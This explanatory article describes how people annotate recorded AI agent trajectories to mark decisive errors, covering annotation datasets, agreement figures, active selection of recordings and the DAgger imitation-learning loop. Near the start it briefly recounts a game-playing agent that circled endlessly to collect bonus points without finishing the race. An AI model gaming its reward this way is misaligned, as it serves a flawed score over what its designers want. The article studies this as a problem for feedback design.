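# Human corrections of AI trajectories: marking where an agent should have acted differently

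## What it means to correct a recorded trajectory

Engineers can record everything an AI agent does during a task. A person who reviews the recording can mark a moment when the agent should have acted differently, and can sometimes say what it should have done. This feedback is called a correction. People correct robot arms, programs that play video games, and software agents that operate a phone or write code. Engineers then train the agent on the corrections so that it does better next time.

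Corrections are most useful where nobody can write down in advance what good behaviour is. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, recall an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points and learned to circle forever, collecting bonuses without finishing the race. They attribute this to treating a hand-written scoring rule as the whole definition of the task, when it is only evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designers want. A correction adds evidence from someone who has seen what the agent does.

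### A mug, a laptop and ten steps

A recording might show a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee to a shelf in ten steps. At step 4 the arm turns onto a path over an open laptop, at step 7 it spills some of the coffee, and at step 10 it sets the mug on the shelf. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used a similar scene in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Their simulated arm carried a coffee cup across a table with a laptop on it and a person nearby, and they stored each attempt as 21 successive positions.

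A *state* is the situation at one step, which here means the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the mug, laptop and shelf. An *action* is what the agent does in that state, such as moving the gripper ten centimetres to the left. A *trajectory* is the whole recorded sequence of states and actions. Real recordings usually divide a task into far more than ten steps. The Minecraft recordings that Shah and colleagues supplied to competitors hold 20 state-action pairs for every second of play, so five minutes of play fill 6,000 steps. Each state in them is a video frame together with information such as the player's inventory.

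A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In current agents the rule is usually a neural network, and there are two main ways to train it. *Behavioural cloning* is supervised learning in which the network learns to reproduce the actions that were recorded with each state. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries actions, receives a number called the *reward* after each one, and adjusts its policy to maximise its total reward.

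The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is an estimate of the total reward to come if the agent takes that action now and acts well from then on. It lets us judge an action before we know all its consequences. Suppose the arm earns 10 points for delivering the mug, loses 1 for every step it spends above the laptop, and loses 20 for a spill. If it goes round the laptop at step 4, it can still earn 10. If it turns over the laptop, the best it can do is retreat after one step and earn 9. The two Q-values differ by one point, although the recorded attempt, with three steps above the laptop and a spill, scored −13. An early mistake can look minor by this measure, which is calculated as if no further mistakes follow.

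For most tasks nobody has such a list of points. Engineers can instead train a *reward model*, a second network that learns from human judgements to score behaviour, and let reinforcement learning optimise its scores. The usual raw material is the *preference pair*: two pieces of behaviour, with a label for the one that a person prefers. As Kaufmann and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers A to B with probability

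1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))),

where R is the total score of each piece. Equal scores give one half, and a lead of two points for A gives about 88 per cent. Training shifts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

### The parts of a correction

A correction can include the moment the agent went wrong, a verdict on what it did there, the action it should have taken instead, and the person's reason in words. Few corrections include all four, and annotation projects differ a good deal in which they ask for.

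A person has to mark where the agent should have acted differently, because the recording doesn't include that information. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of agents that write code in a terminal, the logs hold every action but don't show when a chain of errors began or what caused it, so the researchers had people review the recordings and decide those labels. A marked moment isn't always a mistake. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes an annotation platform on which people can mark the few decisive steps in a long task, such as picking up a key and opening a door in a maze.

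Other projects ask annotators to judge each step, which also shows where the agent went wrong. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators reviewed recordings of agents using a computer and labelled each informative step as aligned or as one of three kinds of misaligned, 2,264 actions in all. The annotators for *Mobile-R1* (2025), a phone agent, also supplied what the agent should have done. They kept its correct commands, replaced the wrong ones, and rewrote its written reasoning where it was mistaken or redundant. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) had annotators name the step at the root of a failure and explain their choice using the recording. Software for this work is still at an early stage. *Annotrace*, a 2026 workbench, is meant to provide a structured way to annotate recordings of agents, because the usual monitoring platforms only display them.

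On the mug recording, an annotator might do any of the following.

- Leave a bare mark: "step 4, error". This supplies the where and the verdict. It leaves open whether the arm should have passed to the left of the laptop, to the right of it, or waited.
- Give a replacement action: "at step 4, move left, towards the edge of the table". This supplies what instead, but for one state only. Had the arm moved left, it would have been somewhere at step 5 that the recording does not contain, and the annotator has given no action for that place.
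- Redraw the path from step 4 to step 10, so that it bends round the laptop and ends at the shelf. The where is the point at which the new line leaves the old one, the verdict is implicit, and what instead now covers seven steps.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define a correction much like the redrawn path, as a change to a stretch of behaviour that improves on the original. Because they worked in simulation, they could enforce this definition by returning the simulator to a saved state, letting an expert policy continue from there, and keeping the result only if it earned more reward. An annotator who draws a line over a recording of a real arm has no such check, so the new path looks better but hasn't been tested.

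None of these corrections gives the person's reason. A learner cannot tell from one redrawn path whether the person objected to the mug being near the laptop, to its height above the table, or to something else that the new path changed. A short explanation, such as "keep liquids away from electronics", would tell the learner which it was and would also apply to a phone or a keyboard.

Kaufmann and colleagues use "correction" only for improvements that people make after the fact. They call it an intervention when someone steps in while the agent is still acting. An operator who seized the arm at step 4 would save the laptop, but the recording would not show the spill, and we could only estimate what the arm would otherwise have done.

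### Corrections beside other kinds of feedback

Most feedback that people give to learning agents doesn't identify a specific point in the trajectory. The table compares the three corrections of the mug recording with the most common alternatives. None of these forms of feedback includes a reason unless the person adds one in words.

| Form of feedback | Where | Verdict | What instead | What the person must do |
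|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare mark | Yes | Yes | No | Find the moment |
| Replacement action | Yes | Implicit | For one step | Find the moment and know a better action |
| Redrawn path | Yes | Implicit | For a stretch | Imagine how things would have gone |
| Full demonstration | No | No | For the whole task | Perform the task well from start to finish |
| Comparison of two whole trajectories | No | Relative | Only by example, if one of the two is good | Watch both and choose |
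| Scalar rating | No | On the whole | No | Keep a steady scale from one recording to the next |

A demonstration is detailed, but it isn't tied to anything the agent did. Someone who demonstrates the mug task may never bring the arm near the laptop, so the demonstration won't show what to do when the arm is already above it. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, notes that some people may be unable to demonstrate tasks with continuous control at all. A rating is quick to give, but a 6 out of 10 means little unless the same person would give a 6 again tomorrow. Comparisons avoid that problem because the person judges two recordings against each other. However, each answer carries little information, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on such answers can base its rewards on an accidental difference between the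 recordings.

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that someone making a correction has to imagine a course of events that never happened, in which a different action leads to a better result. Measurements so far only partly support the expectation that this is more tiring than choosing between two videos. Merker and colleagues asked 12 people to choose between pairs of simulated paths, and compared their answers on a standard workload questionnaire with those of 12 others from the same team's earlier study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). The earlier group had guided a robot arm by hand, in demonstrations aimed at whatever the robot had misunderstood. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for choosing and 31.7 for guiding. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for choosing and 24.2 for guiding, a gap that could easily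 be chance in groups of this size. Without physical demand, the averages were closer, at 20.1 and 22.7. Choosing therefore took less physical effort, but it is unclear whether it also took less thought. Correcting a recording with a mouse takes little physical effort, so choosing would save little of it there.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) reported similar results in an older study, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. Users preferred a system that added comparisons to their demonstrations and thought the robot did the task better, but they did not rate the system easier to use. Several complained that the computer took about 45 seconds to produce each comparison.

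*Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) showed 34 lay people recordings of two learning robots, one cleaning a room and one pushing a box of medicine across a table, and asked how they would help, without prescribing the form of that help. The 204 answers included verdicts, corrective advice, demonstrations, facts about the room or the task, and deliberate restraint. Many answers combined several elements. One participant would encourage "shorter, more precise movements" because the arm "sometimes moved dramatically horizontally", which gives both an alternative and a reason for it. Others wanted to fit the robot with sensors or remove some of the vases, which no correction of a trajectory can express. The participants could not actually intervene, so the study is evidence of what help people would like to give, but not much evidence of how well they would give it.

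Forms of feedback can also be compared by how much an agent learns from each when the feedback is perfect. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues trained reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. Several kinds, including corrections, did well, but *descriptive* feedback, which attaches a score to a type of situation and action, generally gave the best results. Since a program produced all the feedback, the experiment leaves out the effort and errors of real people, and it would be rash to choose a form of feedback on this basis alone.

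### Why a single moment can be worth more than a verdict on the whole

A mistake at one step changes every later situation. The turn at step 4 put the arm above the laptop at step 5, where it would otherwise never have been, and led to the states at steps 6 and 7. A policy trained only on deliveries without mistakes has no practice in such situations, so one error makes the next more likely, and in behavioural cloning the total error can grow faster than the length of the task. If a person rates the whole attempt "bad", the rating applies to all ten actions, although the first three were fine and the last three may have been the best available after the spill. The learner has to work out from many such ratings which action was to blame, a problem called *credit assignment*. Marking step 4 removes most of this problem. A choice between "good" and "bad" gives at most one bit of information,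 while picking out one step in ten gives up to 3.3 bits, and one step in a thousand up to about ten.

This holds only if the person picks the right moment. Someone could just as easily mark step 7, where the coffee lands. The arm might then learn to hold the mug steadier, but it would still carry it over laptops. Kaufmann and colleagues cite earlier work warning that people who mark progress and setbacks within a recording may favour short-term actions that are easy to judge, and fail to convey what they want over the long run. They also note that feedback on single steps is much easier to learn from but often tedious to give.

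Engineers can turn a well-placed correction into a training signal in several ways. They can add the replacement action to the behavioural cloning data as an action to imitate. Where a game already supplies a score, they can use the correction as a constraint that gives the person's chosen action a higher Q-value than the agent's. They can convert marks of progress and error into a reward. A redrawn path can serve as a demonstration, as half of a preference pair with the original path, or as evidence of how much the person cares about laptops compared with short routes. Takeovers of a live robot provide actions to imitate and indicate where the policy fails. The timing of a correction can also be a signal, as can the stretches of behaviour that a person watched and did not correct.

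## How annotators decide which moment was the mistake

The instruction "mark the mistake" can mean at least three things. An annotator may look for the first thing the agent did wrong, the moment when the failure became visible, or the earliest step at which a different action would have turned the failure into a success. Researchers call the third of these the *decisive error*.

The first wrong step, the decisive error and the moment the failure becomes visible can fall at different places in one recording. Suppose the arm carrying the mug also made a small slip at step 2, swinging too wide and losing a moment, and everything else went as before. The first wrong step is then step 2, and the failure becomes visible at step 7, when the coffee spills. The decisive error is the turn at step 4, because if the arm had gone round the laptop, it would have delivered a full mug despite the earlier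 slip.

Agents often recover from their errors, so the first wrong step is a poor guide to why a run failed. In *Failure as a Process*, coding agents recovered from at least one error in 71 per cent of their successful runs. The step where the failure becomes visible can be just as misleading. In one run from the same study, an agent tried at step 2 to move into the project's folder. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong folder. An error message appeared only at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work. An annotator who marked step 23 as the mistake would be correcting a command that would have worked in the right folder.

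The study therefore records three times for each failed run: the decisive error, the first visible sign of failure, and *lock-in*, the point after which the agent never recovered. Half of the failed runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, lock-in by about step 12 and a visible sign by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In the mug example, lock-in comes at step 7 at the latest, because the arm cannot put the coffee back. In 39 per cent of the failed runs, the decisive error left the agent no step in which to recover, while in 239 of the 1,184 runs lock-in came more than ten steps after the error. Lock-in means only that this agent did not recover, and another agent might have.

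### What the counterfactual definition assumes

The definition of the decisive error comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who studied teams of language-model agents that take turns at one task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, put it in a form that a program can apply. Let τ be a recording, and let Ω(τ) be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let R(τ, t, a′) be the run that results when someone replaces the action at step t with a better action a′ and the agent continues from there. The steps at which one replacement would rescue a failed run are

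C(τ) = { t : Ω(τ) = 0 and Ω(R(τ, t, a′)) = 1 },

and the decisive error is the earliest of them, t* = min C(τ). (The formula printed in the paper has the 0 and the 1 the wrong way round.)

The mug run failed, so Ω(τ) = 0. Replacing the action at step 4, 5 or 6 would have prevented the failure, by sending the arm round the laptop or by pulling it back before the spill. The set is therefore {4, 5, 6}, and the decisive error is step 4. Step 2 is not in the set, because without the slip the arm would still have turned towards the laptop at step 4.

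The definition treats outcomes as all or nothing, so someone has to decide whether a mug that arrives with three drops missing is a success. It also assumes a perfect replacement action. If the replacement is poor, the run fails again and the true mistake drops out of the set, but if it is too clever, the set can include steps that were not mistakes. For example, the arm did nothing wrong at step 3, but sending it round the far side of the table at that point would have avoided the laptop. Step 3 would then be marked as the mistake because it comes before step 4. *AgenTracer* guards against this by asking for the smallest change that fixes an error at that step, without giving away the solution.

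Which step counts as the mistake also depends on what happens after the replacement. *AgenTracer* simulates the later steps again, which requires an environment that engineers can return to an earlier state. This is easy for software in a sandbox but hard for a kitchen. An agent that acts partly at random may also succeed the second time by luck, and the method would then blame a harmless step. The original definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* instead assumes that all later actions become correct too. Taken literally, this would make the slip at step 2 decisive, since correcting it and everything after it also saves the coffee. In practice, the annotators had to use their judgement to pick out the most severe mistakes.

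Another problem is that a run with two obvious, separate mistakes can have no decisive error under the formula. Suppose the arm spills the coffee and then, at step 10, puts the mug on the wrong shelf. If the agent carries on by itself after each replacement, correcting step 4 still leaves the mug on the wrong shelf, and correcting step 10 still leaves the spill. No single replacement rescues the run, so C(τ) is empty.

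For *AgenTracer*, a language model that had the right answer proposed a correction at each step, starting from the first, and a program re-ran the task with each correction until one succeeded. The researchers also corrupted single actions in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, because they already knew where the error was. This gave them more than 2,000 labelled recordings without human annotators. People who review recordings can seldom test every step, so they have to judge from what they see, using a procedure that researchers give them.

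### Tracing back from the visible failure

In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 204 failed runs of agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Six trained members of the research team labelled the runs with a tool that shows the task, the agent's written reasoning, and the screen before and after every action.

1. Confirm that the run failed, and find where the failure shows.
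2. Go backwards from there, comparing what the agent meant to do at each step with what happened on the screen.
3. Decide whether each step contains a new error or only passes on an earlier one, and stop at the earliest step that introduced a new error leading to the failure.
4. Record that step, the type of error (from a list of 30), the evidence for it in the recording, what the agent should have done instead, and a confidence rating, which is lower if another explanation remains plausible.

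In one recording, an agent had to add up monthly sales in a spreadsheet and draw a line chart. The finished chart had points but no lines. The annotators traced this back to step 21, where the agent wrote that it had already selected the chart type "Points and Lines", although the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. Their correction was to select "Points and Lines" before going on.

Some recordings have no step to mark as the mistake. The annotators attributed 10 of the 204 failures to a flaw in the task or its scoring. In another 20, no click at any step would have been better, because the agent should have stopped and reported that the task was impossible.

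*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure for coding agents. The annotator starts from the failing test, finds the step that produced the error, and asks which earlier decision led to that step. The annotator keeps tracing back until the preceding steps contain no error, or until the cause has nothing to do with the agent's earlier decisions. The annotators, who also wrote the paper, had a reference solution and could enter the computing environment to check their guesses. Each annotated all the runs of a given task, so they could compare how different agents had approached it.

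The guidelines in *CodeTracer* include rules for doubtful cases:

- An ambiguous step, such as a partly correct edit, counts as incorrect, and the annotator notes the ambiguity.
- A setup step that fails for outside reasons, such as a network timeout, counts as incorrect only if the agent could have avoided the problem.
- If several stages of the work contain errors, the earliest stage with an error that set off the failure takes the blame.

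Such rules make the labels more uniform but not necessarily more accurate. An agent trained to avoid every step labelled incorrect would also learn to avoid some edits that were partly right.

*Failure as a Process* had 1,794 runs and more than 63,000 steps to cover, so it used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to draft the labels with supporting evidence. Two people then independently read each complete failed run, checked the evidence and decided every label. The experts who labelled *Who&When*, the dataset published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, worked in three rounds. First they divided the recordings among themselves and flagged the labels they were unsure of. They then discussed those labels until everyone agreed, and finally checked one another's work.

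| Dataset | Recordings | Who labelled them | Agreement before discussion | How they settled disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CUADebug* | 204 failed runs | Two people per run, able to see a model's proposal | Same step in 85.8% of runs | Discussion |
| *CodeTracer* | 3,326 or 4,354 runs, successes included (the paper gives both totals) | One person per run, two for a random 15% | κ = 0.73 | No procedure given |
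| *Failure as a Process* | 1,184 failed runs | Two people per run, starting from a model's draft | Weighted κ of at least 0.94 for the three times | Discussion |
| *Who&When* | 184 failed runs | One of three experts per run | No overall figure; each expert was unsure of 15–30% of labels | Discussion until all agreed, then cross-checking |

Cohen's kappa (κ) is 0 when two annotators agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The weighted version gives partial credit for near misses, so a score of 0.94 doesn't mean that two people chose the same step 94 per cent of the time.

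Two people who start from the same draft may agree because the draft influenced them both, an effect called *anchoring*. The pattern in the table fits this, since the highest kappa comes from the study in which everyone began with a draft, and Li and colleagues mention no drafts. But the measures and tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion. There is also some evidence against anchoring. When the *CUADebug* team tested several models as debuggers, the step each model picked matched the final human label in only 17 to 47 per cent of cases. If the proposals on the annotators' screens were about as good, the annotators must have rejected most of them. Neither study had people label the same recordings with and without a draft, which would measure the effect directly.

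### Whether the correction repaired the run

Researchers can test a label by returning the agent to the marked step, supplying the correction and seeing whether it now succeeds. *CUADebug* did this with 144 failures of an agent built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each run was replayed to just before the marked step, and the agent then continued with the human diagnosis and correction in its instructions. It completed 46 of the 144 tasks (32 per cent), compared with 20 (14 per cent) when it had only a history of its earlier attempt. With a diagnosis written by a model, it completed 28 per cent. The agents that received a diagnosis also received extra descriptions of the screen after every action, which may explain part of the gain.

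About two-thirds of the runs therefore failed again despite the correction. By the strict counterfactual definition, the marked step in those runs was not a decisive error, at least for this agent. The annotators may still have been right, because the agent didn't carry out the correction successfully in nearly half of the 144 runs. The researchers counted only 75 in which it avoided the original error, and in some of those it failed in another way.

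The team also let the agent continue from the end of its failed attempt. The human diagnosis then raised the success rate from 12.5 to 29 per cent, almost as high as when the agent restarted before the mistake. Returning to the exact moment seems to have added little, probably because an agent can undo most mistakes on a desktop computer. With the mug, though, even a perfect diagnosis at step 8 would come too late.

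In a related test with coding agents, Li and colleagues gave each of five models a diagnosis of its failed run as a hint and let it try again with the same budget. All five solved more tasks. Software wrote the diagnoses, so the result is evidence that locating errors helps, but it doesn't test the human labels.

### How long labelling takes, and how well models do it

The three experts who labelled *Who&When* spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on 184 recordings, or about 27 minutes per recording. Much of this work was investigation. If an agent had searched the web and found no answer, the annotator had to visit the same sites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

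Models are much cheaper than human annotators, but in published tests they have been poor at finding the mistaken step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the best of three methods found the right step 14.2 per cent of the time and the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time. A few months later, *AgenTracer* reported that Claude Sonnet 4 found the right step in 19 per cent of the long recordings from a hand-built team of agents and 39 per cent of the shorter recordings from automatically assembled teams. A small model trained for the task scored 21 and 37 per cent. Random guessing would score roughly 3 and 10 per cent on recordings of typical length. In the 2026 tests on desktop recordings, the best result on the 144 Claude runs was 29 per cent for the exact step and 48 per cent within two steps.

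*CodeTracer* scores a model on the whole set of faulty steps it reports, using F1, a measure that combines the share of reported steps that are truly faulty with the share of faulty steps that the model found. Models given a plain prompt scored 16 to 19 per cent. They scored 46 to 48 per cent when software first arranged the recording into a tree, separating steps that changed something from steps that only gathered information. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so current performance may be considerably better.

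Some of the apparent errors may lie in the human labels. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model re-read 88 of the *Who&When* recordings to find the step that first introduced the fault behind the failure. The model chose the same step as the human experts in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. In the earlier cases, the wrong assumption was usually already in the agent's plan, and the step the experts had marked merely acted on it. In most of the later cases, the experts had marked a real error that the agents went on to repair, while a different error caused the failure. No human checked the model's choices, so they are weak evidence about which label is right in any one run. They do show how easily two careful readings can diverge, even when they answer closely related questions. The two choices were within one step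 of each other in 66 per cent of the short recordings and 45 per cent of the long ones.

Using a text search, Wang and colleagues also found that 26 of the 58 hand-built runs in *Who&When* crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of them, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had given. Annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs. Correcting that agent's action might be sensible, but it might not have saved the run.

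Runs with several errors are also common. In 34 of the 95 failed runs the team examined, from *Who&When* and a second collection, a second, causally independent fault also contributed to the failure. An annotation form with room for only one step can't record both faults. The *Who&When* rule is to mark the earliest decisive error, which gives annotators a consistent answer, but engineers who train on these labels can't assume that every unmarked step was good.

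### Judging with hindsight

An annotator reviewing a recording knows how it ended, and can pause and go back. An operator watching a robot live has neither advantage, and presses the button a moment late. But hindsight can also lead the annotator to mark an action as a mistake when the agent had no way of knowing better. If a box had hidden the laptop from the arm's camera, the turn at step 4 would still be the decisive error. But a policy trained to go left in that situation would be learning to avoid something it can't see, and might start to avoid boxes.

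*Failure as a Process* gives an idea of how much hindsight contributes. A separate model read only the opening part of each of 600 runs and judged whether the run had already passed lock-in. It detected 18.2 per cent of the runs that had when given only the name of the task, and 28.8 per cent when also given the task's main requirements. For errors that consisted of ignoring a requirement, detection rose from 3 to 22 per cent. People might do better than the model, but the result suggests that annotators should have the full requirements in front of them.

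Judging the agent in hindsight was probably fair in most of these runs, because the annotators attributed 58 per cent of the decisive errors to information that the agent already had, or could have checked, and then ignored, forgot or misread. A correction can teach something in these cases because the agent could have found the clue. The annotators attributed 9 per cent to the environment, where a different action may not have helped. It would help if annotators separately recorded whether the agent could have known better, so that engineers could leave out corrections that depend on facts the agent couldn't have known.

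### Choosing which recordings to show

Reviewing a recording takes nearly half an hour of expert time, so it matters which recordings people review. Methods for choosing them come mostly from older robotics research, which also offers an alternative to naming a single mistake. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), Cui and Niekum proposed that a person cut a trajectory into good and bad segments. On the original mug recording, someone might cut after steps 3 and 7 and label the middle segment bad and the other two good, so that two cuts label all ten actions. An action counts as good only if it was the best one available in that situation. Carrying on above the laptop at step 5 is therefore bad, while taking the mug on to the shelf after the spill is good.

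The learner keeps a large set of candidate reward functions, each of which is a guess about what the person wants. Under any one candidate, the probability that action a in state s is good is

e^(αQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(αQ(s, b)),

where Q is the Q-value under that candidate, the sum runs over every available action b, and α expresses how far the learner trusts the labels. The probability that the action is bad is one minus this. Candidates that fit the person's labels gain weight and the others lose it.

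The same calculation lets the learner predict which trajectory would be most informative. For each action, it calculates how far the weights would shift if the person called the action good, and how far if the person called it bad. The *expected information gain* is the average of these two shifts, weighted by how likely each answer is. The learner adds up the gains along each trajectory, counting later actions somewhat less, and shows the person the trajectory with the highest total. To keep the behaviour intelligible, it considers only trajectories that would be ideal under one of its candidates.

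Cui and Niekum tested this on simulated grids of 64 squares. Trajectories of eight steps needed two cuts on average, so two marks gave eight labels. For the same number of marks, the method learned more than one based on naming the right action in selected situations. That comparison treats a cut as no more work than naming one action, although a person has to watch the whole trajectory to place a cut. A program that knew the right answers made all the cuts, so the experiment did not test how consistently people would place them.

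Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose by risk instead. For each possible starting state s, they calculated how much the robot's current policy π would lose under each candidate reward R, compared with the best policy for that reward:

loss = V*(s) − V^π(s),

where V is the expected total reward from s onwards. They then took a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th, which is called the *value at risk*. The robot acts from the state with the highest value at risk, and the person cuts the resulting trajectory into good and bad segments as before.

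Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidate reward functions. The arm's policy loses 2 points under all of them from one starting position. From another, it loses 20 points under 10 of them, perhaps because those 10 penalise carrying coffee over electronics, and nothing under the other 90. The average loss is 2 in both cases, but the values at risk are 2 and 20, so the person sees the arm start from the second position. Teaching can stop once the highest value at risk falls below a chosen limit. Cui and Niekum's method has no comparable limit on how badly the robot might still perform.

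Choosing a trajectory by information gain takes far more computation than choosing one by risk. On the 64-square grids, Brown and colleagues measured 866 seconds for information gain and 0.01 seconds for risk. Information gain is slower because, for every action it considers, it has to re-estimate its candidates once for each possible answer. It still learned more from each trajectory, so it might be the better choice if a person's time were very expensive and the learner could prepare its questions overnight. When someone is waiting at the screen, risk is the only practical option of the two, and it did better than choosing at random.

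Both methods generate new behaviour for the person to judge. Engineers could use the same scores to rank existing recordings, but they would need to compute the best policy for each of many candidate rewards, which is feasible on a small grid but not for an agent that operates a desktop computer. In a later thesis, Callaghan (2024) had the learner also choose the form of feedback, using information gain to select among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and good-or-bad critiques.

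The recent datasets of computer-use and coding agents use much simpler filters. Li and colleagues removed runs that timed out and successes of fewer than ten steps, and for their benchmark they kept long runs in which one error clearly led to the next. The *Who&When* team took only 30 tasks from one of its two sources for the hand-built agents, because the long logs were so hard to annotate. Wang and colleagues left out recordings of more than 200,000 characters, reasoning that neither a person nor a model reads those in one pass. These filters make labelling manageable but favour recordings in which the mistake is easier to find.

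## Training an agent to imitate the corrected action

The simplest way to use a replacement action is to treat it as a one-step demonstration. Behavioural cloning trains the policy to output the action the person chose when given the state the agent had reached. In the mug recording, the correction "at step 4, move left" adds one training example.

One example is rarely enough to teach the arm a whole task, because the retrained arm may go wrong at the next unfamiliar place it reaches. Someone then has to record and correct the new attempt too.

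### The DAgger loop

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) turned this repetition into a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation).

1. An expert performs the task a few times, and engineers train a first policy on those recordings by behavioural cloning.
2. The policy performs the task itself, and the engineers record every state it reaches.
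3. The expert goes through those states and gives the action they would have taken in each.
4. The engineers add the newly labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and finally keep whichever policy does best in a validation test.

The data therefore pair the states the agent reaches with the actions the expert chooses. The expert would label all ten steps of the mug recording. At steps 5 and 6, the label would be to back away from the laptop, an action that a flawless demonstration never includes. The next recording shows where the arm goes after it moves left at step 4, and the expert labels those states as well.

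An early policy can be so poor that it spends most of its time in states a better policy would never reach. DAgger therefore allows the expert to choose the action at some randomly selected steps, less often in each round. In practice, Ross and colleagues often got the best results by leaving the policy in full control after the first round.

### How errors grow with the length of the task

Suppose a cloned policy chooses the wrong action in 1 per cent of the states that the expert visits. The task takes 100 steps, and the agent loses one point for each wrong action. If mistakes had no lasting effect, we would expect one per run. But a mistake can take the agent to an unfamiliar state, and in the worst case all its later actions are wrong too. It then loses 100 points if its first mistake is at step 1, and 51 if it is at step 50.

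Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost compared with the expert can grow with the square of the task's length. If T is the number of steps and ε the error rate, the bound is

extra cost ≤ T²ε,

which here is 100² × 0.01 = 100. A run of 100 steps cannot cost more than 100 points, so the bound rules nothing out. In the worst case just described, the average cost is about 37 points. For a task of 10 steps it is 0.53 points, and for 20 steps it is 1.97, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the damage.

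The corresponding bound for DAgger is

extra cost ≤ uTε + a constant,

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To see where this comes from, imagine that the policy acts for the first few steps and the expert then finishes the task. Letting the policy act for one more step makes a difference only if it errs at that step, which has probability ε, and the difference is then at most u. Handing over all T steps in this way adds at most uTε. With u = 1, the result is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1 point. If the expert needs about five steps to put a mistake right, it is 5 points.

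This improvement depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the expert can recover from the agent's mistakes. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the road can steer back within a few steps, so u is small. But if the agent spills coffee, even an expert can't put it back in the mug. If every later step with a half-empty mug counts as a cost, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is no better than the one for cloning.

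The two bounds also define ε over different sets of states. For cloning, it is the error rate in states that the expert visits. For DAgger, it is the lowest error rate that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve over all the states visited during training, including those reached through the agent's mistakes. Recovering from a mistake may be harder to learn than avoiding it, so an ε of 0.01 for cloning doesn't imply the same value for DAgger.

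The proof also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the training loss to have a single, clearly defined minimum. Simple linear policies can meet the second condition, but neural networks generally do not. Even when both conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that one of the policies trained along the way is good, and it may not be the last one.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, using linear policies that seem very small today. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the policy had to keep a kart on a track floating in space, and a person supplied the correct steering for each image. More laps of ordinary demonstration didn't improve the policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of one lap each, and it never fell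 off after fifteen.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and never showed how to get free. DAgger's recordings included Mario standing against an obstacle, and the program labeled those moments with the actions that would free him. The best DAgger policy travelled an average of 3,030 units through stages about 4,250 units long. Only the racing game tested labels from a person, who can get tired or misjudge distances, and that person had to supply just one number per image.

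### Labelling actions without being in control

A driver sees how the car responds and can ease off at once if a turn is too sharp, but an annotator labelling a recorded moment has to choose the right steering angle without seeing its effect. If annotators choose badly, DAgger trains the policy on incorrect labels.

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested this with ten students familiar with robotics. The students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster by rotating its base and extending or retracting the arm. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then taught the robot in two ways, with the order balanced across the group. In one, the student gave 40 more demonstrations. In the other, the robot made 40 attempts, in two rounds of 20, and the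 student labelled them afterwards. The labelling tool played each attempt at half speed while the student used a mouse to indicate the movement the robot should have made, and an overlay showed the size of that movement.

Policies trained on 60 recordings succeeded in about 60 per cent of tests when all the recordings were demonstrations, and in about 40 per cent when some were labelled attempts.

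Laskey and colleagues then asked five of the students to demonstrate the task again and to reproduce their own movements with the labelling tool. If the students had labelled as they acted, the correlation between their movements and their labels would have been close to 1. It was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm.

The poor labels may not explain the whole gap. The robot's own attempts often took it into awkward positions where it had to back out or turn sharply, and such movements are harder to learn. Policies trained on these attempts also made larger errors on labels the researchers had held back, averaging 3.4 millimetres against 2.1 for the other policies. The study also had only ten people and two rounds of labelling, which is a weak test of a method meant to improve over many rounds.

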